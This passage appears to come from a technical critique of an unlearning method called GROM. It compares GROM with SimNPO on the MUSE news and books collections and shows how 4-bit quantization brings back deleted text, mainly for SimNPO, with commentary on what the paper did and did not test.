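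The 38% isn't comparable with the residual accuracies above because an attempt counted as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in a limited list of candidates, which is easier than getting it as the model's reply. That standard makes sense for something like a password, where an attacker can try several guesses. It is less informative for a person's native language, since a short list of common languages would often include the right one anyway. The experiment is better evidence that a model can retain information after its reply changes than of how many facts would leak after thousands were deleted.

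### Recovery through 4-bit rounding

A deleted text can also return when no one is trying to recover it. Developers often quantize a model before releasing it, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Suppose neighboring values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so quantization undoes the change.

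*GROM* compares the closed-form method with SimNPO on MUSE before and after 4-bit quantization. Each pair in the table gives the score at full precision, then at 4 bits:

| Model | Verbatim recall of deleted text | Recall of deleted content | Recall of retained content |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **News** | | | |
| Before deletion | 58.3 → 45.8 | 62.9 → 55.6 | 54.3 → 48.5 |
| Retrained without the news | 20.8 → 19.7 | 33.3 → 36.5 | 53.8 → 47.7 |
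| SimNPO | 2.3 → 38.7 | 44.8 → 48.2 | 39.7 → 47.4 |
| GROM | 15.7 → 13.5 | 24.0 → 22.8 | 26.4 → 20.9 |
| **Books** | | | |
| Before deletion | 99.6 → 94.5 | 58.3 → 36.2 | 67.0 → 50.6 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 → 14.1 | 28.9 → 24.5 | 74.5 → 62.1 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 → 72.5 | 0.0 → 34.0 | 48.3 → 52.4 |
| GROM | 2.4 → 2.9 | 36.9 → 29.4 | 65.6 → 45.1 |

The SimNPO model regained most of its verbatim recall of the deleted text. On the Harry Potter books, its recall score rose from zero to 72.5, about three quarters of the original model's 4-bit score. On news, it recovered to 85% of the original's 4-bit score. The privacy score also returned to the original model's level, so an attacker could again tell that the model had trained on the deleted articles.

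The paper states that quantization reduced retained recall for every method, but its figures show an increase for SimNPO on both collections. This increase supports the rounding explanation, because if quantization reverses the small changes that unlearning made, it should also repair the damage those changes did to retained recall. At 4 bits, SimNPO's scores for retained content are within two points of the original model's.

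GROM's verbatim recall stayed low, which is a clear advantage over SimNPO, but most of the measured knowledge of the books was still there. The quantized GROM model scored 29.4, compared with 36.2 for the quantized original. *GROM* takes the absence of recovery as a sign that the edit removed the content instead of hiding it. That is plausible for verbatim text, but the edit left most of the knowledge in place, so there was little to recover. Quantization also reduced GROM's retained recall by a larger share than the original model's, 31% against 24% on the books.

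GROM may resist quantization because of where it edits rather than how it calculates the edit. It changed one matrix in each of four layers, about 180 million of Llama-2-7B's 6.7 billion weights. If a method spread a change of the same overall size evenly across the whole model, each weight would move about a sixth as far, and quantization would be more likely to round it back. *GROM* did not test SimNPO restricted to the same four matrices, which would have separated the two explanations. It also did not quantize models after MEMIT or AlphaEdit, so its result is weak evidence of how well other closed-form deletions would survive.
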